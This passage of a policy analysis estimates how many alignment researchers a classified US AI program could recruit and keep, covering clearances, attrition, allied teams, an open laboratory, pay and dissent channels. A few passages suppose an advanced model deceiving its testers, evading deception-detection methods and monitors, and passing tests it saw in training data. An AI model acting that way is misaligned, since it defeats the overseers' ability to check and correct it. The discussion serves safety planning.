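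The venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 64 percent at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2025) gives 78 percent for Google DeepMind and 67 percent for OpenAI. If the same share left each year, annual attrition ranged from 11 percent at Anthropic (1 − √0.80) to 20 percent at Meta (1 − √0.64). These figures cover all kinds of employees, many of whom left for better offers. The National Security Agency's rate for technical specialists is much lower, at 5.6 percent, but it describes people who had already chosen secret work. Alignment researchers new to secrecy would probably leave faster, so the table uses the top of the company range.

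With these values about 68 people join (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.15), and 43 remain after two years.

### What an eight-month wait costs

A recruit who stays two years loses a third of that time to an eight-month wait for clearance. The group loses a slightly larger share because the wait comes at the start, when the fewest recruits have left. If the 68 recruits start together and leave at a steady 20 percent a year, they supply about 109 person-years over two years, but only 67 of those come after clearance, a loss of 38 percent.

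The wait could easily be longer or shorter. Even fast-track federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and if hiring and vetting ran one after the other, a recruit might not see the model for a year. But waits have been falling. The fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases took 205 days at the end of 2025 and 148 days a quarter later, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026). The council also wants agencies to make most preliminary decisions for high-risk posts within 45 days by late 2028, though a preliminary decision rarely gives access to compartmented information.

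### An open research arm and a wartime emergency

In one of the other two cases, the closed program adds an open arm, where researchers without clearances study less sensitive models and publish. In the other, a war or similar crisis leads the president to admit citizens of close allies.

| Case | Eligible | Cleared | Willing | Join | Yearly attrition | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
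| Closed program, citizens only | 50% | 90% | 15% | 68 | 20% | 43 |
| Open arm, in addition to the closed program | 90% | Not needed | 20% | 168 | 15% | 121 |
| Wartime emergency | 70% | 90% | 30% | 189 | 10% | 153 |

The open arm recruits from the 932 people who did not join the closed program. The estimate excludes 10 percent of them as ineligible, because the Energy Department's weapons laboratories already ban nationals of adversary countries and an open arm nearby might do the same. The share willing to join is a guess, though it fits the preference for basic research in Aiken and colleagues' survey. The resulting estimate of 168 recruits may be optimistic, since it exceeds the UK AI Security Institute's 100-odd technical staff.

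The open arm more than triples the headcount, but its staff could not examine the secret models. If each of them is worth a third of a cleared researcher to the program, the 168 open-arm staff are equivalent to 56 cleared researchers. Some people who would have accepted a clearance would also choose the open arm instead. If a quarter did, the closed program would shrink from 68 to 51. The open arm might therefore weaken the team working directly with the dangerous models while making the program look better staffed.

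In the emergency, the eligible share rises to 70 percent because the fifth of the field that works in Britain can join. Willingness doubles to 30 percent, which is still below the 45 percent of Oppenheimer's chosen physicists who came to Los Alamos. It may not rise further, because a foreign threat mostly persuades people who were already inclined to help. Aiken and colleagues found that a greater foreign threat would increase willingness among 40 percent of those who felt positive about Pentagon projects, but only 9 percent of those who felt negative.

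The emergency figures also assume that the crisis lasts. The Institute for Law & AI expects the government to need outside specialists within days or weeks, far sooner than it could give them security clearances. Without waivers like those Groves granted, almost none of the 189 could start in time for a short crisis. Once the crisis ended, many would leave together, as the division leaders at Los Alamos did, instead of at a steady 10 percent a year.

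Suppose instead that the state imposes secrecy on existing American companies, and that they employ 200 alignment researchers. If 65 percent are citizens, officials clear 90 percent of those, and 70 percent of those cleared stay, the program keeps about 82 people. That is more than the closed program recruits from a pool five times as large, because staying is easier than moving. But the companies would lose 70 foreign researchers at once, and the rest might be unable to work on their own models until their clearances arrived.

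### Which input has the most room to improve

Because the model multiplies the shares together, a 10 percent relative increase in any one of them adds 10 percent to the staff. But some shares have more room to rise than others. In the opening example, doubling the eligible share from 40 to 80 percent doubles the recruits from 108 to 216, while raising the clearance rate from 90 to 100 percent adds only 12.

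For the closed program, the most useful comparison is how much cleared work each change would add in the first two years.

| Change to the closed program | Cleared work over two years |
|---|---|
| No change | 67 person-years |
| Clear everyone who is eligible and willing | 75 |
| Halve attrition to 10 percent a year | 78 |
| Admit allies, so that 70 percent are eligible | 94 |
| Cut the wait from eight months to two | 98 |
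| Double willingness to 30 percent | 134 |

Willingness has the most room to improve, since 85 percent of the people who could be cleared would not join. But officials can shorten the clearance queue by paying for more adjudicators, and a president could probably admit allies by order, while nobody can order researchers to trust the program. Speeding up clearances would add almost four times as much research work as eliminating clearance denials, so relaxing security standards to get more staff would address the smaller problem.

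### What the multiplication hides

Multiplying averages gives too low an estimate if citizens are more willing to join than foreign nationals. Suppose that a field of 1,000 people is split equally between the two groups, and that 20 percent of citizens and 10 percent of foreign nationals are willing. Average willingness is then 15 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 75 eligible and willing people (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.15). The true number is 100 (500 × 0.2), because the citizenship rule mostly excludes people who would have refused anyway. A survey that reported willingness without citizenship would therefore lead to an estimate a quarter too low.

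The inputs can also move together over time. The emergency raises eligibility and willingness at once, which almost triples the number of recruits (1.4 × 2 = 2.8). A government that punished one researcher for an unwelcome safety finding could lower willingness and raise attrition in the same week. Very good and very bad results are both therefore more likely than if each input varied independently.

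The model counts a new graduate and the head of a team equally. If 100 people in the pool are experienced enough to lead teams, the closed program gets about seven of them and still has four after two years. If they are half as willing to join as others, because they have more pay and reputation to lose, it gets about three and still has two after two years. A program could therefore reach its hiring target and have almost nobody able to overrule a manager on a technical question.

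When one researcher leaves a lab, others may follow. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left. Tom Hurd, whose company Zeki Data compiled the figures, told Nolan that departing researchers were founding companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". Fortune (2026) described a faster case at Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI startup, where reports of at least two more departures followed within days of the first.

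If each person who leaves persuades an average of *r* others to go, one resignation eventually leads to 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, or 1/(1 − *r*), departures, including the first. With *r* at 0.5, a decision that made ten of the 68 resign would lead to 20 departures. The attrition figures from AI companies already include the usual number of people who leave because colleagues did, so this calculation applies only to sudden shocks. Acceptances can spread in the same way, which is one reason the first few offers are especially important.

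The model also leaves out later hiring. If the field keeps growing at the rate in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a pool of 1,000 would gain about 210 people a year. At the closed program's rates, about 14 of them would join, roughly as many as the program loses in its first year. The headcount could therefore hold near 68 instead of falling to 43, but beginners would be replacing experienced researchers.

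DeepMind's record suggests that departing staff can become harder to replace. According to Nolan, it hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each departure in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think tighter publication rules may have contributed, though rivals' pay and shares were also drawing people away.

### How many a program would need

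*Ten people on the inside*, an essay on AI companies that spend little on safety, argues that ten thoughtful staff could substantially reduce the risk from such a company. The closed program would easily have that many. But the essay's argument relies partly on outside researchers doing work the ten can use, and classification would make it hard to tell those researchers what the ten needed.

Existing teams suggest a higher number. The 2025 forum count put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40, about what the closed program has left after two years. Parmy Olson's count for Bloomberg, which used a looser definition, found that safety staff made up about 3.4 percent of employees at four leading companies. At that ratio, a program of 2,000 people would have 68 safety staff, coincidentally the same number that joins in the closed case. But Olson argued that the companies employ too few, and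 a program ahead of all of them would also face failures that nobody had seen before. The Institute for Law & AI sorts the specialists needed in an AI crisis into eight categories, and 43 people would provide only about five for each.

At the other extreme, a comment under the forum post argues that a few thousand people can make progress on a major technical problem, citing the Human Genome Project and the CERN particle physics laboratory at about 3,000 researchers each. The comparison is loose and its figures came from a chatbot, but if it is right, a program would need several times as many alignment researchers as now exist.

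The closed program would attract an estimated 13 recruits if every input were at the worst end of its plausible range, and about 310 if every input were at the best end. Willingness accounts for most of that spread, so a survey asking alignment researchers whether they would accept specific terms would narrow it more than better clearance statistics would. Estimates of how many researchers are needed vary much more, from ten to 3,000, and a survey of recruits can't narrow that range.

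## Arrangements that could reduce the loss

In the estimate, a secret program lost more alignment researchers to refusal than to any other cause, but the remedies for ineligibility and delay are older and better tested. Most of these remedies would give more people access to more secret information.

### Admitting some foreign nationals

The limited access authorization, the existing exception for foreign nationals, only covers information up to Secret, and an advanced model built by a secret program would almost certainly be Top Secret. A president could raise that limit because it is set by executive rules, not by statute. Each authorization would still cover one person, one project and a particular set of information. That would suit a Canadian who came to install a model-monitoring method they had invented, but it would be much less suitable for a researcher who suspects a model of deceiving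 its testers. The researcher may have to follow the evidence from test results into the training data, and would need new permission at each step.

A technology control plan could cover more people. It is a set of written rules that lets foreign staff work near controlled information without seeing it. The plan lists the rooms, networks and files that are off limits, and the employer usually issues distinctive badges, briefs coworkers and has each foreign employee sign the rules. American defense contractors and universities already use these plans. A secret AI program could also match the depth of vetting to each person's access. Someone who only sent questions to a model over a monitored connection might need a basic check, while someone who handled its weights would need a full investigation. Khawam and Schnabel recommend similar risk-based vetting for AI companies.

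The UK AI Security Institute vets staff according to their post, and provides the best evidence that graded vetting helps with hiring. But it tests models that companies sell to the public, so a leak there would do less damage than a leak from a secret program.

Control plans also protect files better than ideas. A researcher who can't open the weights can still hear over lunch which training method worked. To prevent that, managers would have to keep foreign staff out of meetings as well, which would create another set of compartments, and compartments are bad for alignment research.

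Allied governments could also send whole teams, as Britain did to Los Alamos. Each government would vet its own people and vouch for them, and American officials would decide what the team could see. The United States and Britain have long had such arrangements, including a 1958 agreement on nuclear weapons and staff exchanges between their electronic intelligence agencies. In the estimate, admitting allies added 40 percent to the program's cleared work.

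A British team might exclude many of the Britons a program wanted, because those who had spent years at American companies might not meet Britain's residence rules. A French researcher at Google DeepMind in London could join only if Britain agreed to sponsor non-citizens, as it did with refugees in 1943. The host would also be exposed to the ally's vetting mistakes. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, came to the Manhattan Project with the British mission.

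American officials who wanted to stay ahead of every other country would object to sharing results with an ally. The ally would also have reason to be cautious. British scientists helped build the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. The program could likewise send a British alignment team home as soon as it stopped needing them.

### Shortening the wait

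An interim clearance takes weeks instead of months to get, but it rarely gives access to compartmented information. The program could plan for the remaining wait by having new recruits work on public models, developing tests and monitoring tools that they would later apply to the secret one. If it left them idle, it would waste those months and probably lose some of the recruits.

Officials could also let researchers into the compartments before investigators finish. Groves did this during the war and afterwards admitted doubts about some of the people he had let in. In the estimate, about 75 citizens are eligible and willing, and officials eventually refuse seven or eight of them as too great a risk. Early access could let all of those people study the model for months before they were refused. Initial checks would catch some of them, but probably not those with a well-prepared cover story.

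Clearing people before the program needs them avoids that risk, but someone has to sponsor their clearances. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that agencies find out which of their contractors already employ AI security specialists, add crisis clauses to future contracts, and keep some experts on retainer under what it calls "zero-hour" arrangements. A nonprofit such as METR or Redwood Research could hold a contract and have a few staff cleared years in advance. Those staff would have to accept continuous vetting and report their foreign travel for a program that might never need them. Some nonprofits would refuse because a standing defense contract would make them look less independent.

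The institute also recommends administrative fixes, including more money for investigators, wider acceptance of clearances from other agencies, and a shorter period over which past drug use counts against an applicant. Accepting these clearances would help few alignment researchers at first, since hardly any have held one. More adjudicators would probably help most, because adjudication takes the longest.

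### The Strategic Reserve

In Memorandum 11, the White House gave the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel office, 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of specialists from outside government. A few planning meetings would arguably have met that requirement.

On December 1, the personnel office briefly put a draft recruitment page online at scout.gov, the first public sign of the reserve. Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Washington Sun, says a spokesperson called the publication an error but confirmed the page reflected Trump's order. By early December the reserve had no open application process and no publicly known members.

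The idea resembles the national AI reserve corps that the Institute for Law & AI proposed in 2025, but differs in ways that matter for recruitment.

| Feature | Institute for Law & AI's proposal | Draft page for the Strategic Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Help in many kinds of AI crisis | Advise the Defense Department in emergencies |
| Clearance | The corps vets and clears members in advance | Applicants must be US citizens with clearances |
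| Terms | Pay and job protection similar to military reservists' | Volunteers keep their day jobs |
| Legal status | Special government employee, a temporary category | Probably the same |
| Preparation | Regular joint exercises | None reported |

The clearance rule could defeat the reserve's purpose. Dagens' account leaves unclear whether applicants must already hold a clearance or must obtain one after they apply. If they must already hold one, the reserve will draw on former officials and defense contractors' staff, and nearly all alignment researchers will be ineligible because nobody has ever sponsored them. If they must obtain one after applying, the reserve would solve the sponsorship problem, and a secret program could later recruit from a list of people who could start within weeks.

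Conflicts of interest are the other difficulty. Officials said that volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. That rule makes sense for buying software, but in an emergency caused by a Google model, it would exclude the people who know the model best. The Institute for Law & AI also expects ethics rules to deter company researchers, because many might have to sell shares or options to serve for a few weeks, and some restrictions would continue long afterward. Companies may also resist lending staff during a crisis, when they need the same people.

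Dan Meyer, a lawyer, told The Washington Sun that using unpaid outsiders "has been tried, and it has been difficult". Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called such advisers a "band aid" for a government that has pushed out thousands of its own technical staff. Her criticism applies more strongly to a secret program. Reservists could advise after a failure, but they would not be there during training, when alignment researchers can still prevent one.

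### Changing the employer and the pay

The physicists of 1943 bargained for a contractor-run laboratory, and scientific independence later helped weapons laboratories keep their staff. A contractor-run laboratory can also pay more than an agency. Federal rules cap how much of a contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse, but the cap is more than $600,000 a year, and agencies can make exceptions for scarce specialists. The company researcher in the earlier example wanted $930,000 to accept secrecy. A contractor's offer of $650,000 would fall $280,000 short of that, while an agency's offer would fall $735,000 short.

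In exchange for this flexibility, the government pays a management fee and gives up some direct control. Some professors at the University of California campaigned for decades to end its management of Los Alamos and Livermore, and an AI company's employees might object just as strongly if their employer agreed to run such a site. Working for a contractor also does not protect people from the state. Wen Ho Lee, for example, worked for the University of California when he lost his job.

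In Memorandum 11, Trump also told agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities to recruit AI specialists. Special federal rates generally stop near a cabinet secretary's salary, about $250,000, so this route would leave the same company researcher $680,000 short. It could be enough for a nonprofit researcher who earns $200,000 and would accept secrecy for a salary of $240,000.

The rules on borrowing staff have a similar bias. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies take employees on loan and split the cost with their employer, but for-profit companies can't take part. An agency can appoint company researchers as expert consultants, but they may not do work that its regular employees already do. The institute wants Congress to open the loan scheme to companies or create a hiring authority for AI security specialists. One reasonable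 objection is that a researcher on loan from Anthropic or OpenAI would have divided loyalties, and the institute says an expanded scheme would need safeguards against undue influence.

The US Tech Force, a two-year program for technical staff, used quick hiring rules and aimed to hire 1,000 people a year, according to LawAI's paper *US Tech Force*. By mid-November 2026 about 500 engineers had started (Robles 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). So the government can recruit hundreds of engineers this way, though more slowly than it planned. LawAI had warned that clearances would cause delays and that relying on agencies to employ and pay the recruits would cause friction. Success in a general program for engineers is also weak evidence of whether experienced alignment researchers would come.

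### An open laboratory beside the secret one

People who refuse secrecy, or cannot get a clearance, could study public models in an open laboratory next to the classified program and publish their results. The estimate suggested that such a laboratory could attract far more people than the secret core, and the preference for basic research in CSET's survey supports this. American policy since 1985 has been to leave unclassified basic research unrestricted wherever possible, so the legal boundary is familiar.

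The difficulty is scientific, because alignment work doesn't divide neatly.

| Task | Possible on public models | Needs the secret model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing better training signals | Comparing methods at small scale | Checking that the method still works at full scale |
| Reading a model's internal computations | Inventing the techniques | Adapting them to the model and interpreting the results |
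| Testing for deception | Inventing types of test | Running the tests, including some that nobody has published |
| Building monitors and restrictions | Most of the design | Finding out whether the model can get around them |
| Explaining a failure | Reproducing something similar | Examining the training data and half-finished versions |
| Deciding whether to continue training | Proposing general standards | The decision itself |

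An open laboratory could therefore do much of the inventing but little of the checking. Developers train models on vast amounts of public text, so a published test may end up in the training data. The model could then do well on that test without behaving well elsewhere, so the secret team would need tests that even its open colleagues had never seen.

If the two groups cannot talk, both do worse work. Suppose the open laboratory publishes a method for detecting deception, and the secret team finds that its model evades it. The secret team can't report this, because doing so would reveal how capable the model is. The open laboratory spends another year refining a method that no longer works on the systems that matter most, and companies go on relying on it. Meanwhile, the open researchers may already have found the cause of a failure that puzzles the secret team, but nobody can tell them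 that the team needs the answer.

Cryptography has been through something like this. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for protecting commercial and government data. Its designers and the NSA knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers and strengthened the design against it without explaining their choices. Outsiders suspected for years that the agency had planted a weakness. Academics published the same attack around 1990, and some ciphers designed by others in the meantime turned out to be vulnerable to it. IBM's Don Coppersmith explained the design in 1994. The secret group had passed on useful advice without revealing the reason for it, but other designers couldn't learn from it.

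A secret AI program could train a small public model to have the same flaw as the secret one and ask the open laboratory to study it. It could also employ a few cleared people who spend time in both places and suggest topics without explaining why. Both methods would leak some information, because an observant foreign intelligence agency would notice the open laboratory suddenly switch problems. Security officers would therefore want to approve each request, which would slow the exchange.

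Whether the open laboratory helps the program depends on how much it can exchange with the secret team. In the estimate, the laboratory attracted 168 people but drew 17 away from the secret team. The program would therefore lose more than it gained if each open researcher contributed less than about a tenth as much to its safety as a cleared one (17 ÷ 168). A tenth seems easy to reach if cleared colleagues can steer the open work, but doubtful if the two groups can share only published papers. The laboratory's papers could still help AI companies and other governments, so the public might benefit even if the program did not.

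### Binding limits on use

Firm limits on military use might have kept Caitlin Kalinowski, and perhaps Turner, from leaving. The most detailed proposal for such limits is the one Turner sent to DeepMind's chief executive. He later published a version that any company could adopt, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*.

Turner's framework sets two limits on a company's AI. The AI may not select and attack targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each attack, and it may not turn bulk data into individual profiles of people who are not already specific subjects of investigation. The framework would still allow missile defense, logistics and the analysis of named suspects.

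A review body of seven would judge contracts against these limits. Four members would come from AI research, two from the teams that work with government customers and one from outside AI research, such as a specialist in the law of war. If a contract might break one of the limits, the body would have ten business days to review it before it is signed, with one possible extension of the same length.

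The review body could not block a contract. Only the chief scientist or chief executive could overrule an adverse finding, and would have to explain the decision to the body in writing. If a majority of the body still disagreed, its disagreement would go on record, and a larger majority could take the matter to the company's board. Every year the body would tell all the company's AI employees how many times leaders had gone ahead despite an adverse finding, but not on which contracts. Leaders who wanted to weaken or abolish the body would have to give the same employees 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings.

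Turner's proposal would also let employees ask whether the project they worked on complied. If they learned that leaders had overruled an adverse finding, the company could not require them to continue or hold a request for reassignment against them. Someone like Sofia Liguori, who opposed the military work whatever the rules, would not have these protections if the project complied.

This design is harder to apply to classified work. Two or three members would hold Top Secret clearances, examine classified projects and write unclassified summaries for the others. Turner argues that these summaries would belong to the company, so the government could not classify them. Officials would probably disagree, because a cleared member's conclusion that a weapon lacks human control could reveal something about the weapon. Turner would also have the company refuse any contract whose secrecy rules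 prevented this oversight, but a company the state had taken over would not have that choice.

The Pentagon mainly objects to a supplier having a veto. Under Turner's proposal, the company could still suspend its AI within 72 hours of finding a likely violation, and sealed networks could use only models limited to tasks such as translation or maintenance. In Memorandum 11, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that the military depends on. He also told them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Exceptions can last no more than a year. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms.

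The objection has some force. iTnews (2026) reported a senior Pentagon official's fear that a breach of existing AI contracts could stop a model mid-operation. Turner's framework allows for milder restrictions where a sudden suspension would endanger people, but a commander would still have to trust a company to use that discretion well. But the Pentagon has tolerated limits before. According to the University of Oxford's *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026), the administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the company a $200 million contract in July 2025, then six months later ordered that all contracts allow any lawful use.

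That reversal gives researchers good reason to doubt limits that exist only in a contract. Much reporting suggests that the deals are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual federal rules on contract clauses and disputes. According to a Lawfare analysis, the only safeguards and means of enforcement in these agreements are those the parties negotiated.

Limits the state imposes on itself would avoid the Pentagon's objection, because no company could switch anything off. Congress could ban certain uses, and an independent body could check compliance. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* proposes technical review bodies with security clearances and legal authority to verify that safeguards work in classified systems. Several of Turner's ideas would fit such a scheme better than a company. The yearly count of overruled findings could go to all cleared staff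 and a congressional committee, and the right to move to another project could apply across the program. Legal limits would be slower to obtain and harder to adjust, but a defense secretary could not withdraw them by memorandum.

### Keeping people who have joined

Researchers already accept long delays before publishing. DeepMind has reportedly held back some strategic papers for six months, so a secret program that promised a publication decision within 60 days could compare well. But DeepMind's review ends when a researcher leaves, while a secret program's would continue.

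A review deadline does little unless missing it has consequences. In 1972 a federal appeals court said that the CIA should answer a former employee within 30 days, but authors have often waited much longer. John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, submitted a book at the end of 2019. After about four months, the career official reviewing it concluded that it no longer contained classified information. The White House then began a second review, and the government sued him.

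A secret AI program could reduce the loss by letting authors publish if reviewers miss a deadline, and by sending disputes to a panel that includes scientists from outside the program. It could also issue a list of subjects that would always remain open, such as general methods for testing models, so that recruits know beforehand what they could work on later. Rushed reviewers would probably refuse papers to be safe, so the panel matters at least as much as the deadline. Security officers would object that a rushed reviewer could instead let a secret through.

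People who fear AI itself probably value protected channels for dissent more than publication rights. A 1998 law already gives intelligence staff and contractors one such channel. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. Turner modeled some of his deadlines on this procedure.

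The procedure has two weaknesses for alignment researchers. The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and a manager could describe a dispute over an ambiguous safety test that way. The procedure also depends on officials who may be the subject of the complaint. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and Congress received it only after the dispute became public. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following spring.

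Congress could deal with the first weakness by naming certain events that staff may always report, such as a model deceiving its testers or managers continuing a training run after a failed test. For the second, researchers could have the right to go directly to a few cleared legislators and their technical staff. This would add little security risk, since those people already receive some of the government's most sensitive secrets. Program managers would more likely object that legislators might leak a report or use it to attack the program.

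A reporting channel does not protect researchers if they can lose their clearances for using it. The law already forbids agencies to revoke clearances in retaliation for protected reports, but the revocations of 2025 showed how easily a president can bypass normal procedures. Contractors' employees already get a better hearing than agency employees when their clearances are at risk, which is another reason to have a contractor run the laboratory. A program could also keep paying researchers in full during a suspension and bar managers they had criticized from taking part in the decision. Courts could enforce stronger rights if Congress created them. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court was reluctant to intervene partly because Congress had not authorized courts to do so. The government could still suspend a suspected spy's access at once and hold a fair hearing afterward, which would address officials'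 likely objection that it must be able to remove such a person immediately.

The simplest promise a program could make is that researchers can return to open work, though it may also be the hardest to keep. The program could offer fixed terms of two or three years, allow researchers to join competitors afterward, and help declassify enough of their work to show the next employer. Temporary service suited the wartime physicists and some staff of the UK AI Security Institute. But researchers who left a secret AI program would take away ideas that a rival could use at once, so security officials would want long restrictions on their later jobs, and those restrictions would make others less willing to join.

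### Which arrangements have the best support

| Arrangement | Loss it reduces | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster and earlier clearances | Delay | Official waiting times | Strong |
| Contractor-run laboratory | Refusal and leaving | Weapons laboratories since 1943 | Strong for physicists, untested for AI |
| Allied missions and other exceptions | Ineligibility | Los Alamos, and the British share of the field | Fairly strong |
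| Vetting scaled to access | Ineligibility and delay | UK AI Security Institute's hiring | Moderate |
| Open laboratory | Refusal and ineligibility | Surveys and the same institute | Moderate |
| Higher pay | Refusal | Pay gaps, but mixed results at the two institutes | Mixed |
| Binding limits on use | Refusal and leaving | Surveys and the reasons a few people gave for resigning | Suggestive |
| Review deadlines, dissent channels and appeals | Refusal and leaving | Mostly the harm done where they were missing or failed | Indirect |
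| Strategic Reserve | Delay | None, since it had not opened | None yet |

Official records show convincingly that faster clearances would save months, but in the estimate, making researchers more willing to join could add more cleared work. The evidence is thinnest for the arrangements most likely to change researchers' minds, partly because no government has offered alignment researchers binding limits or a trustworthy way to object inside a secret program. Deadlines, hearings and a right to move projects would cost little, so a government could reasonably adopt them without waiting for better evidence.

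Some of the arrangements conflict. Open discussion inside Los Alamos helped both scientists and spies. A program can admit many foreign nationals and separate them with control plans, or admit fewer and let them talk freely. The smaller group is probably better for alignment research, so the most promising way to widen eligibility would probably also make the research worse.

Company researchers know the most about advanced models and cost the most to attract. Letting them keep their shares would compromise the program's independence by giving them a financial interest in how it treats their former employers, but making them sell would exclude many of them.

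The open laboratory competes with the secret one for the same people, especially if it offers interesting work and good pay. A program could reduce the competition by letting researchers move between the two and keep their clearances active while working in the open one. But those researchers would know the program's secrets while they published and traveled, so their papers would have to go through the review that the open laboratory was meant to let them avoid.
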